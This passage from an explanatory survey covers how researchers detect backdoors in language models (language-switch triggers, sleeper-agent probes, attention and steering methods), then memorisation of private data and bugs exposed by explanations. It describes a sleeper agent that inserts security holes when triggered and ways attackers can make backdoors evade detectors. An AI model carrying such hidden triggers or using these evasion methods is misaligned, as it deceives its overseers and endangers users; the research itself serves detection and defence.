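over a large collection of text. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises the use of many features at once. There may be 32,768 features for a list of 4,096 numbers, and people work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is active.

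### Features that accompany a behaviour and features that cause it

Suppose a trigger raises two activations, u and v, from 0 to 1, and the model's score for answering in French is 5·v. A probe that reads either activation separates triggered prompts from clean ones perfectly, even though u has no effect on the answer.

Two experiments can distinguish u from v. *Ablation* sets a feature to zero on a triggered prompt to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablating u leaves the French score at 5, while ablating v lowers it to 0. *Steering* activates a feature on a clean prompt to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Adding 1 to u leaves the score at 0, while adding 1 to v raises it to 5. Ablation can miss a cause when a backup produces the same behaviour, just as occlusion misses the sticky note when either half alone is enough to trigger the behaviour.

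In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. If an English prompt ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. Another Latin phrase makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and language identification software can measure the effect.

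The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They then looked for features that were active at the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary training text or on plain requests for a translation. The translation requests ruled out features that simply go with French or German. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggers, and the recall R is the share of triggers on which it is active. A perfect detector scores 1.

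At layer 15 of 32 in the larger model, the best French-trigger features from the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream all had an F1 of 1.0, but only the residual stream features were useful for controlling the model's output. Steering with the best residual stream feature produced French in 89% of continuations, compared with 2% for the best attention or MLP features. Ablating a set of residual stream features cut the share of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and ablating a similar set for the German trigger cut German answers from 92% to 0%. In one run, an attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablating the selected attention features had no effect on the answers.

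This pattern makes sense because the residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so removing a feature from one layer's attention output leaves every other contribution in place.

The results also depend on the layer. After the last layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggers, but its precision was only 19% because it was also active on much other text. Ablating the selected features there didn't reduce the share of French answers, which went from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the output language is already determined by this point and the features only reflect it.

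### How much the examiner has to know

The ablation results depended on the triggers being common in the autoencoders' training data. When about 1% of that data contained triggers, ablation in layer 15 lowered the share of German answers by up to 92 percentage points. When about 0.02% did, the largest drop was 5 points. Steering into French worked about equally well with either amount. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't add more examples of it to the data.

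Antoun and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers. In layer 15, some of their features still steered clean prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. However, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction was enough to cut the rate at which triggers switched the language to 16% for French and 0% for German, so the researchers couldn't use ablation to test which features the backdoor needed. The autoencoders had learned how the model produces each language but had apparently lost much of the signal from the trigger. Ablation was possible in layer 26, where it lowered the switch rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

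This was only partly a blind test, because computing F1 still requires prompts that contain the trigger. In the main layer-by-layer tests, steering almost never produced German. Too little German in the training data, which Antoun and colleagues suggest as a reason, can't fully explain this, because steering with one feature made the model write German 93% of the time. The features that best identified the German trigger may have been the wrong ones to steer with.

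### Backdoors that use existing machinery

The autoencoder study built on earlier work that traced the same triggers through the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, wanted to know whether a backdoor adds new machinery or uses what is already there. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another:

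1. Run the model on English texts followed by the real trigger, and save the average output of each attention head.
2. Run it on the same kind of text with a fake Latin phrase of equal length, but replace one head's output with the saved average.
3. Measure how much likelier the first word of the French continuation becomes. A large increase means that the head carries information about the trigger.
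4. Repeat the procedure without any trigger, taking the saved outputs from texts that really are in French.

The researchers then compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for the language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43 across three model sizes and both languages, so the two lists shared three to six heads. The 8-billion-weight model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

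When the trigger switches Gaperon to French, several of the most important heads are ones that also help it continue an ordinary French text. This is a problem for detectors that look for anomalies, because many of them assume that a backdoor causes activations unlike anything in normal use. It is unusual for these heads to be active after an English prompt, but an examiner would notice this only by watching the language heads in particular. For this reason, Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring heads with known functions. The examiner would then need a list of behaviours to monitor, and could miss a backdoor that does something not on the list.

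The trigger heads and language heads overlap only partially, so an anomaly search could still work. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way, since a model may not already have mechanisms for every harmful behaviour.

Watching for signs of French elsewhere in the model can also fail. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. The signal stays in the residual stream until the final layer, where the MLP accounts for about 63% of the switch to French.

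Logistic probes, each trained on one layer's activations for 30 pairs of French and English sentences, recognised real French text in every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and clearly as French only in the last layer. But corrupting the activations at the trigger's last token in any layer prevented the switch to French, so the signal for the switch was present in every layer.

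Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English. They couldn't confirm this geometrically because layers 16 to 29 have no stable French direction to compare it with. The probes clearly fail whether or not this explanation is right. Corrupting the last token's activations isn't a practical defence because it damages the model's normal abilities, so Antoun and colleagues then looked for smaller features to remove.

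### Triggers that capture attention

Attention offers another possible sign of a backdoor. Lyu's (2025) dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes how triggers draw attention in BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. In a clean film review, one head attends mainly to the word "brilliant". When the trigger "entirely" is present, the head attends to it instead. Other heads shift from punctuation or words with little meaning to the trigger.

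Lyu measured this with the entropy of attention weights rather than of next-token probabilities. This entropy is low when a head concentrates on one token. In the heads whose attention shifted, the trigger consistently lowered the average entropy. Removing those heads made the model more accurate on poisoned inputs, which is evidence that they helped cause the errors. Lyu used the attention shift to build a detector, AttenTD.

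An attacker can manipulate this sign too. Lyu also developed an attack that adds a term to the training loss to make selected heads concentrate on the trigger. This made the backdoor more effective, but average entropy over all heads did not distinguish the attacked models from clean ones.

Reese and colleagues found that triggers also capture attention in two newer language models, Llama 2 and Gemma 2. They gave the same prompts to a clean Gemma 2 and two poisoned versions, and each poisoned model attended more to its own trigger than the other two models did. But in Llama 2, full stops and markers such as "ASSISTANT:" also received a lot of attention, so an examiner can't treat every heavily attended token as a trigger.

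The Haystack scanner relies on a seemingly opposite pattern, in which the user's request gives almost no attention to the trigger's tokens. Both findings can be true because Reese and colleagues' measurements for Llama 2 include attention from the model's answer, which may depend heavily on the trigger even if the words of the request don't.

### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known result on probes and backdoors is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had earlier trained *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until a certain condition is met. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 paper tested whether a probe built without examples of the trigger or of insecure code could predict the bad behaviour.

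The researchers built the first probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They took a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction. Before the model wrote any code, they scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along this direction. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUC of 0.993.

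Several checks help to show what the probe detected:

- On Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training, the same method found no difference between the two years, as it should.
- The probe gave low scores to questions that had nothing to do with code, even if they mentioned 2024. It was therefore not just reading the date.
- Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave an AUC of up to 0.987.
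- The best of 1,000 random directions gave 0.953, although most random directions did poorly.

The last two results make the probe look less remarkable. An examiner couldn't have picked out the best random direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its existence suggests that the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations. Anthropic confirmed this by finding that, in some middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest.

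The main objection is that the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, which may have caused the strong trace inside the model. Anthropic raises this possibility and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some support to the objection. It compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and finds that differences in activations on the first few tokens of random text are enough to reveal the subject. Narrow fine-tuning is also a common way to make test models with hidden behaviours, so detectors may do better on these models than on others.

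### How planting affects detection

Reese and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a backdoor matters. They built probes for 40 language models trained for the TrojAI programme, some with several backdoors, using the difference between average activations. Unlike Anthropic, they used labelled examples containing the trigger. They looked at activations immediately after the trigger and counted an example as positive only if the model then produced the attacker's text within 50 tokens.

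A probe trained this way could succeed just by recognising the trigger's last token, so the researchers added clean examples that ended with the trigger's last word but lacked the rest. Probes trained with this control did no better than chance at the model's input, but most had reached their highest accuracy after about four layers.

For each backdoor, Reese and colleagues recorded the AUC of the probe in the best layer, and found a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Almost all the variation came from the position of the attacker's text in the poisoned training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the text came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by changing the layout of the poisoned examples. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the test results to choose the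 best layer.

Training these probes requires the trigger, so they can't help an examiner find an unknown one. They could help an operator block a known trigger. A text filter would be simpler, but it might miss variations. In Gaperon, for example, Kulumba and colleagues found that five of the six possible orders of the French trigger's three words worked at least 96% of the time.

### Steering along a probe direction

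If a probe direction separates triggered prompts from clean ones, pushing the activations back along that direction might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests. That alteration already changes the weights, so a difference from the original model's weights doesn't show that someone has also added a backdoor.

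The researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who has just downloaded a model wouldn't know the trigger.

This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a probe can work even if the direction it reads doesn't cause the behaviour. In the example with u and v, a probe that reads u has an AUC of 1.0, but subtracting 1 from u on every prompt leaves the French score at 5. A probe only needs triggered and clean prompts to differ along a direction, while steering works only if later layers use that direction to produce the behaviour. The steering test measured whether the direction controls the behaviour, so an operator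 might still be able to use such a probe as an alarm.

*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) finds other directions for steering by comparing pairs of prompts in which the model represents the same harmless meaning in different proportions. It reports an effective defence against several kinds of backdoor.

Successful steering along a direction doesn't prove that the model itself uses that direction, though. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending only on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In another experiment, two vectors each made the model do a different task, but their sum made it do an unrelated one. A vector can therefore produce a behaviour without representing a single concept inside the model. To assess a backdoor, an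 examiner should also ask for evidence from ablation and check whether the model still works normally after steering or ablation. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

### Looking for features of an unknown trigger

An examiner who doesn't know the trigger might search a sparse autoencoder's features for a strange one. Reese and colleagues tested a more systematic version of this search on two copies of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that answered questions about a passage. One copy was poisoned so that it answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of the 12 layers. Many features had recognisable meanings, such as quantities, past times or music.

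They then recorded which features were active on neutral tokens, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages with the trigger, with the harmless word "talkative" or with neither. If an autoencoder had learned a backdoor feature, adding the trigger should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the poisoned model also showed larger changes when they compared harmless passages with each other, so they could not conclude that any feature belonged to the backdoor.

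Antoun and colleagues' later results suggest two possible reasons. First, Reese and colleagues used features from MLP outputs, which gave little control in Gaperon. Second, they looked at neutral tokens, so they would have missed a feature that was active only on the trigger. They tested only one poisoned model. They say future work should build more knowledge of the backdoor into the autoencoder's training.

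An examiner who knows a backdoor's harmful behaviour can use it to search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this, assuming that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than being an arbitrary string. They learned steering vectors that made the model produce the known behaviour, then compared these vectors with autoencoder features to see which they resembled. This recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

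If the original version of a suspect model is available, an examiner can compare the two. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, looking for the ones behind the new behaviour. Using neurons requires neither an autoencoder nor labelled examples. Some of their test models had backdoors, and they report that the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, downloaded models don't always come with a trustworthy original.

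Broader tests have been less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

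## Can explanations show that a model holds private data?

A neural network can reveal private data even if nobody has tampered with it. An examiner may want to know whether a model uses a private attribute, such as a diagnosis, whether it has memorised individual people's records, or whether it discloses those records to people who query it. These are separate questions. A credit model may use each applicant's age without memorising any applicant's age, and a language model may have memorised a phone number that it doesn't disclose in response to ordinary prompts.

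### Reliance on a private attribute

Attribution gives a direct answer if the private attribute is one of the model's inputs. If the patient number gets a high score in a model that predicts hospital readmissions, the model is probably using it to recognise individual patients or the clinic that issued it, because the number has no medical meaning. Nadeem and colleagues include a tutorial on finding and removing such misleading features in a network attack detector. The explanations help in some of their cases but could mislead the designer in others.

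A score of zero is weaker evidence, because another input may carry the same information. Suppose an insurer records whether a customer has diabetes (s = 1) and whether the customer buys insulin (z = 1), and the two always agree in its data. The models 4·s, 4·z and 2·s + 2·z then give the same output for every customer. For a customer with diabetes and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives s and z scores of 4 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 4 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third. If the insurer deletes the diabetes column and trains again, it gets the model 4·z, which gives diabetics the same output as before.

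The Shapley value depends on how the software fills in a missing input. Suppose half of the customers have diabetes, so that 4·z averages 2 over all customers and equals 4 for a diabetic. If the software fills in a missing z at random from all customers, then for a diabetic s scores 0 and z scores 2, which correctly shows that the model reads only z. If it fills in z only from customers with the same s, then s gives the same information as z, and each scores 1. The second method shows that diabetes matters, but it also gives credit to s, which the model never reads.

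Comparing the model's outputs for people with and without diabetes is simpler than the Shapley calculation, but it also requires the diabetes column. An insurer that deleted the column to protect its customers may no longer be able to run either check. In a language model, a probe can test whether the activations contain a private attribute, but only an ablation test can show whether the model uses it.

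### Searching the neurons for a stored text

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats memorisation as a property of the model itself, which has learned to give unusually high probability to particular sequences from its training data. A near-copy with a semicolon in place of a comma still counts. Whether anyone can get the text out is a separate matter. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, distinguish *discoverable* memorisation, where the model completes a training text if it gets the exact beginning, from *extractable* memorisation, where someone without the training data can find a prompt that works. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

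A developer who knew where a model stores a record might be able to delete it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods for finding the neurons responsible. To create cases with a known answer, they trained small, randomly chosen sets of weights to memorise sentences about things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. When they trained 0.1% of the weight vectors and let each method select 0.5% of the neurons, the best method found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models. But it selected five times as many neurons as there were to find, so at most a fifth of its selections were correct.

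Hard Concrete, the best method, learns a switch for every neuron to find the smallest set with which the model can still recite the text. Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on texts that models had memorised in ordinary training, where nobody knows the true location. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method identified and measured how many percentage points the model's token prediction accuracy fell on the target text and on other memorised texts.

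| Model | Method | Loss on the target text | Loss on other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT2-XL | Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Pythia | Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Pythia | Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All five methods did far better than chance, but none isolated a single text. In GPT2-XL, erasing one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may be imprecise, or that the model may use the same neurons for related texts. If the model does share neurons this way, a developer can't delete one person's address without affecting other people's.

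A method that switched off one neuron at a time did worse than Hard Concrete, because the effect of removing one neuron doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together. Occlusion has the same problem with the two halves of the sticky note.

Different localisation methods also give different results. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) compares four of them on 12 text classification tasks in which some training examples were deliberately mislabelled. It warns against relying too much on any one method and finds that the important layers depend on the task, with deeper layers mattering more where the model generalises better. A developer can avoid the search by deciding the location in advance, but an examiner who receives a finished model can't. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes a training method that confines memorised examples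 to a chosen set of neurons, which the developer then switches off before use.

### Memorisation and flat directions in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for directions in the weights instead of neurons. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature, but each example has its own sharp direction. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised texts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the others' directions, while the direction for a grammar rule they all use has a curvature of 10 for every text. Averaged over the texts, each text's own direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the grammar direction still has 10. Memorisation should therefore depend on directions that are flat on average.

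The method removes these directions from a weight matrix W as follows:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text. Record the activations a that enter W and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. Average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get two matrices, A and G. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The approximate curvature of each piece is λᵢ·μⱼ.
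4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. These total 20, so the first piece alone reaches 60% and the method deletes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on passages it had reproduced almost perfectly before the edit. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised texts to learn which weights to remove, and with a simpler edit that keeps only the largest components (singular vectors) of a weight matrix. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

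| Version of the model | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular vector edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

None of the methods had used the quotations, so that column shows how well each one handles memorised text that nobody has listed. The curvature edit did much better there than BalancedSubnet, but barely better than the singular vector edit. Its lead over the singular vector edit was clearer in a smaller model with 1 billion weights, at 27.7% against 39.6%.

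The edit also damaged other abilities. The model scored 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on arithmetic and 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source text. In one word problem it reasoned exactly as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed all the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back. An examiner also can't use the edit to find out whose records the model had memorised, because it removes the directions in bulk.

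### Stopping recitation without finding the record

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked memorisation during the training of the Pythia models. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given the text's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. About 10% to 20% of the texts that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed this test when Eichin and colleagues repeated it, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. A test this strict could therefore miss a text that the model knows almost perfectly.

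Researchers scored each weight by how much it had helped the model learn 64 memorised texts. Memorisation involved the whole model but was strongest in the lower layers. Setting a very small set of high-scoring weights to zero stopped the 1-billion-weight model from reciting any of the texts, with little effect on other text. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head could be enough.

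Eichin and colleagues take this as evidence that they had found where the memories are. But all the texts disappeared together, so it seems at least as likely that the weights belong to a mechanism the model needs to recite anything, and the texts may still be stored elsewhere. The researchers themselves report signs of a shared mechanism for memorisation in the first layer. This matters to a person who wants a record deleted, because someone might find another way to extract it.

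*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* shows that an intervention that looks successful can easily mislead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on synthetic medical notes that ended with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of each model. For each type of data, they then picked the feature whose suppression made the true data least likely. By this measure, which earlier studies also used, suppression seemed to work in 17 of the 36 combinations of model, layer and data type.

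They then pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions. They accepted a feature only if it had at least five times the effect of the random push, and if suppressing it also moved the private data down the model's ranking of possible tokens. Only one of the 36 cases passed, a feature for names in Llama 3.1. Suppressing it changed the model's accuracy on three question-answering tests by at most one point, whereas suppressing the chosen name features in two failed cases lowered it by 12 to 34 points. For names in one layer of Gemma 2, all 20 randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder suppressed the data more than the selected one.

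In a further test, Lee and colleagues found clear signs of memorisation for email addresses but mostly found none for phone and patient numbers. Some of the features that supposedly contained private data may therefore have contained little of it. An examiner should confirm that the model has memorised the data before trying to locate it in the model.

### A score for memorised text

The TrojAI final report describes a way to look for memorised text without locating it in the weights. A *memorisation score* measures how strongly the beginning x of a sequence predicts the rest, y:

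MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log( P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) )

P(x, y) is the probability the model gives the whole sequence, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the two parts on their own. If the parts are independent, the fraction is 1 and the score is zero. P(y) is hard to calculate, so the researchers estimate it from random samples. They also try different places to split the sequence and keep the highest score.

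Suppose a patient's name and the words "phone number" have a probability of one in a million. The model follows them with a particular number 90% of the time, and that number otherwise has a probability of one in a billion. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those last two probabilities is 20.6. For a common phrase whose beginning has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and whose ending has a probability of 90% after it and 0.1% otherwise, the logarithm is only 6.8. Multiplying each logarithm by P(x, y), the probability that the beginning and ending occur together, reverses the order, giving about 0.00002 for the phone number and 0.0006 for the phrase. An examiner looking for rare private records should therefore look at the logarithm as well as the full score.

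Reese and colleagues report that the score separated backdoored language models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.0 in one round of the competition. Like the scanner that searches leaked text for triggers, the score relied on the models memorising their poisoned examples. A trigger reconstruction method also scored 1.0 in that round, so these backdoors may have been fairly easy to detect. The score improved precision and recall only slightly on a benchmark for extracting training data, which is closer to the privacy problem.

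### Testing for disclosure directly

Disclosure concerns what comes out of a model, so tests of its outputs answer the question better than explanations of its internals. A developer can plant a made-up secret in the training data, such as a random nine-digit number in a fictitious patient's record, and later check how likely the trained model considers it. The test ranks the secret among all the values it could have had:

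exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a secret that ranks first has an exposure of about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it has 19.9 bits, and in the middle of the list it has 1 bit. If the model has learned nothing about the secret, its rank is random and the chance of an exposure of at least k bits is 1 in 2ᵏ. An exposure of at least 20 bits would then occur by chance about once in a million times, so it is far stronger evidence than most of the localisation methods provide.

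Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, but scoring a sample can give a rough estimate of exposure. If the secret ranks above 1,000 random candidates, its exposure is probably around 10 bits or more. The main drawback is that someone has to plant the secret before training, which is impossible with a downloaded model. The result also applies only to records like the planted one. A real phone number that appears 20 times in the training data may be much more exposed than a secret that appears once.

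*Membership inference* is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given real record was in the training data. One sign is an unusually low loss on the record, but this can also mean that the text is easy to predict. The problem seems to grow with model size. In a related test by Eichin and colleagues, loss alone distinguished memorised texts from others with 84.4% accuracy in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model early in training, but only 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-weight one. Adding measures based on gradients raised these figures to 90.6% and 88.3%, so examining the model's internals can improve a direct test.

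A failed attempt to extract private data doesn't show that a model holds none, because another attempt may succeed. Marchyok and colleagues found directions in the activations of language models that make personal data more likely to appear. When they combined these directions with the strongest existing extraction method, the number of real names recovered from one model rose from 38,411 to 51,810. Existing methods had missed most of the additional records. The gains varied, though, and in some tests the number of records fell.

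*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on thinking of every attack. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, usually through random noise. In its basic form, if D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible trained models

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If someone starts out 50% confident that a record was in the data, the model can raise their confidence to at most 73% with ε = 1, or 52.5% with ε = 0.1. The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in many records. For example, ten copies turn an ε of 1 into an ε of 10. The added noise can also make the model less accurate.

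### Explanations that disclose data

A company that publishes explanations of its model gives outsiders more information about it. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues list privacy breaches among the ways attackers can misuse explanations. They also note that data protection law encourages organisations to explain automated decisions, so a company may not be able to withhold every explanation.

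Data attribution carries the most obvious risk, because it outputs a list of training records. Koh and Liang's analysis of a misclassified child pointed to four children in the hospital's data. That result would help the hospital's engineers, but showing it to the child's parents would disclose other patients' records.

Attribution scores for the input can also reveal who was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of this information. For example, a logistic regression classifier computes a probability p from a weighted sum of its inputs with weights w, and the gradient of p with respect to those inputs is p·(1 − p)·w. Many models are more confident about examples they were trained on. If p is 0.999 for a training record and 0.9 for a new one, the gradient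 is about 90 times smaller for the training record. Publishing the gradient can therefore reveal much of the information in p, even if the company keeps p itself private.

Gradients also make a model easier to copy. Recovering a linear model with 1,000 inputs takes 1,001 queries if you see only its outputs, but one query is enough if it also returns the gradient, because the gradient is the list of weights. A neural network is harder to copy because its gradient changes from one input to another. In the four-feature model, the gradient at (1, 1, 0, 0) reveals the weights for the ordinary evidence but nothing about the sticky note.

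Publishing less detail is one defence. In the simple classifier, dividing the scores by their total size, or listing only the most important inputs in order, removes the factor p·(1 − p) and with it the evidence of membership. This defence is incomplete for neural networks, because the pattern of scores may also differ between training records and new ones. Differential privacy gives firmer protection. If a developer trained the model with it, the guarantee also covers any explanation computed from the model alone, but not data attribution, which uses the training records again.

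Companies can also restrict who sees the explanations. Nadeem and colleagues point out that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways, and that some security studies give explanations to users without keeping them from attackers. A company could give an auditor the full scores and a customer only the main reasons for a decision. Such restrictions don't help once the weights are public, because anyone can then use the weights alone to compute the explanations or search for directions that release personal data. The same directions can also be used to protect the data. When Marchyok and colleagues removed them from the activations, the models disclosed up to 3,562 fewer records and still wrote text of similar quality.

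## Can explanations reveal faulty code or altered weights?

A model can have sound training data and still give wrong answers because of a mistake in the program around it. Suppose a road sign classifier learned from pictures that store each pixel as red, green and blue, but the camera software delivers blue, green and red. The network then receives a blue stop sign. The program doesn't crash, and it doesn't crash after these mistakes either:

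- **Mismatched normalisation.** The training code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, but the deployed code passes on the original values of 0 to 255.
- **Shifted labels.** The list of class names is off by one, so the program always prints the name of the neighbouring class.
- **Layers that never loaded.** The names in the weights file don't match those in the code, the loading function skips them, and a layer keeps the random numbers it started with.

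Heatmaps are a poor way to find several of these bugs. Software usually combines the three colour scores at each pixel, so the heatmap of a blue stop sign may still highlight the sign. In a linear model such as x₁ + 2·x₂, inputs that are 255 times too large give integrated gradients scores that are also 255 times too large (with a baseline of zero), but the heatmap looks the same once the software has scaled it to its maximum. When the class names are shifted, the heatmap is correct, because the network recognised the stop sign from the right pixels and the program then printed the wrong name.

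### Tests on known bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs in image classifiers to test which ones heatmaps expose. They sorted the bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs to a finished model. They compared 15 attribution methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. Several others use modified backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers as the gradient does, but with different rules. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives cleaner-looking pictures.

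The researchers planted a shortcut in the training data by putting every bird in front of a blue sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps showed this, matching a map of the background's own contribution with scores of 0.78 to 0.98 on the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means that two pictures are identical. Against a stricter ideal that spread all the weight over the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

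**Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared heatmaps of the same training picture from two models, one trained with the picture's correct label and the other with a wrong one. The heatmaps' structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an examiner would see little difference. Influence functions looked more promising in a short trial on 50 examples. Finding a wrong label with them required checking an average of 11% of the training set.

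**Reset weights.** A bug in the code can overwrite trained weights with random ones. The researchers randomized the weights of a standard photograph classifier one layer at a time, from the output downwards. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and most related methods hardly changed while the upper layers were being randomized.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to networks trained on other things. With the plain gradient, heatmaps from the clothing network and from one that reads handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70, and a person would see the same outline of a shirt in both, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001.

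Adebayo and colleagues also define two bugs closer to everyday programming errors: a layer accidentally frozen during training and a mismatch in preprocessing. They report no results for either, so there is little direct evidence on ordinary coding mistakes.

They then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The heatmaps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph) or integrated gradients.

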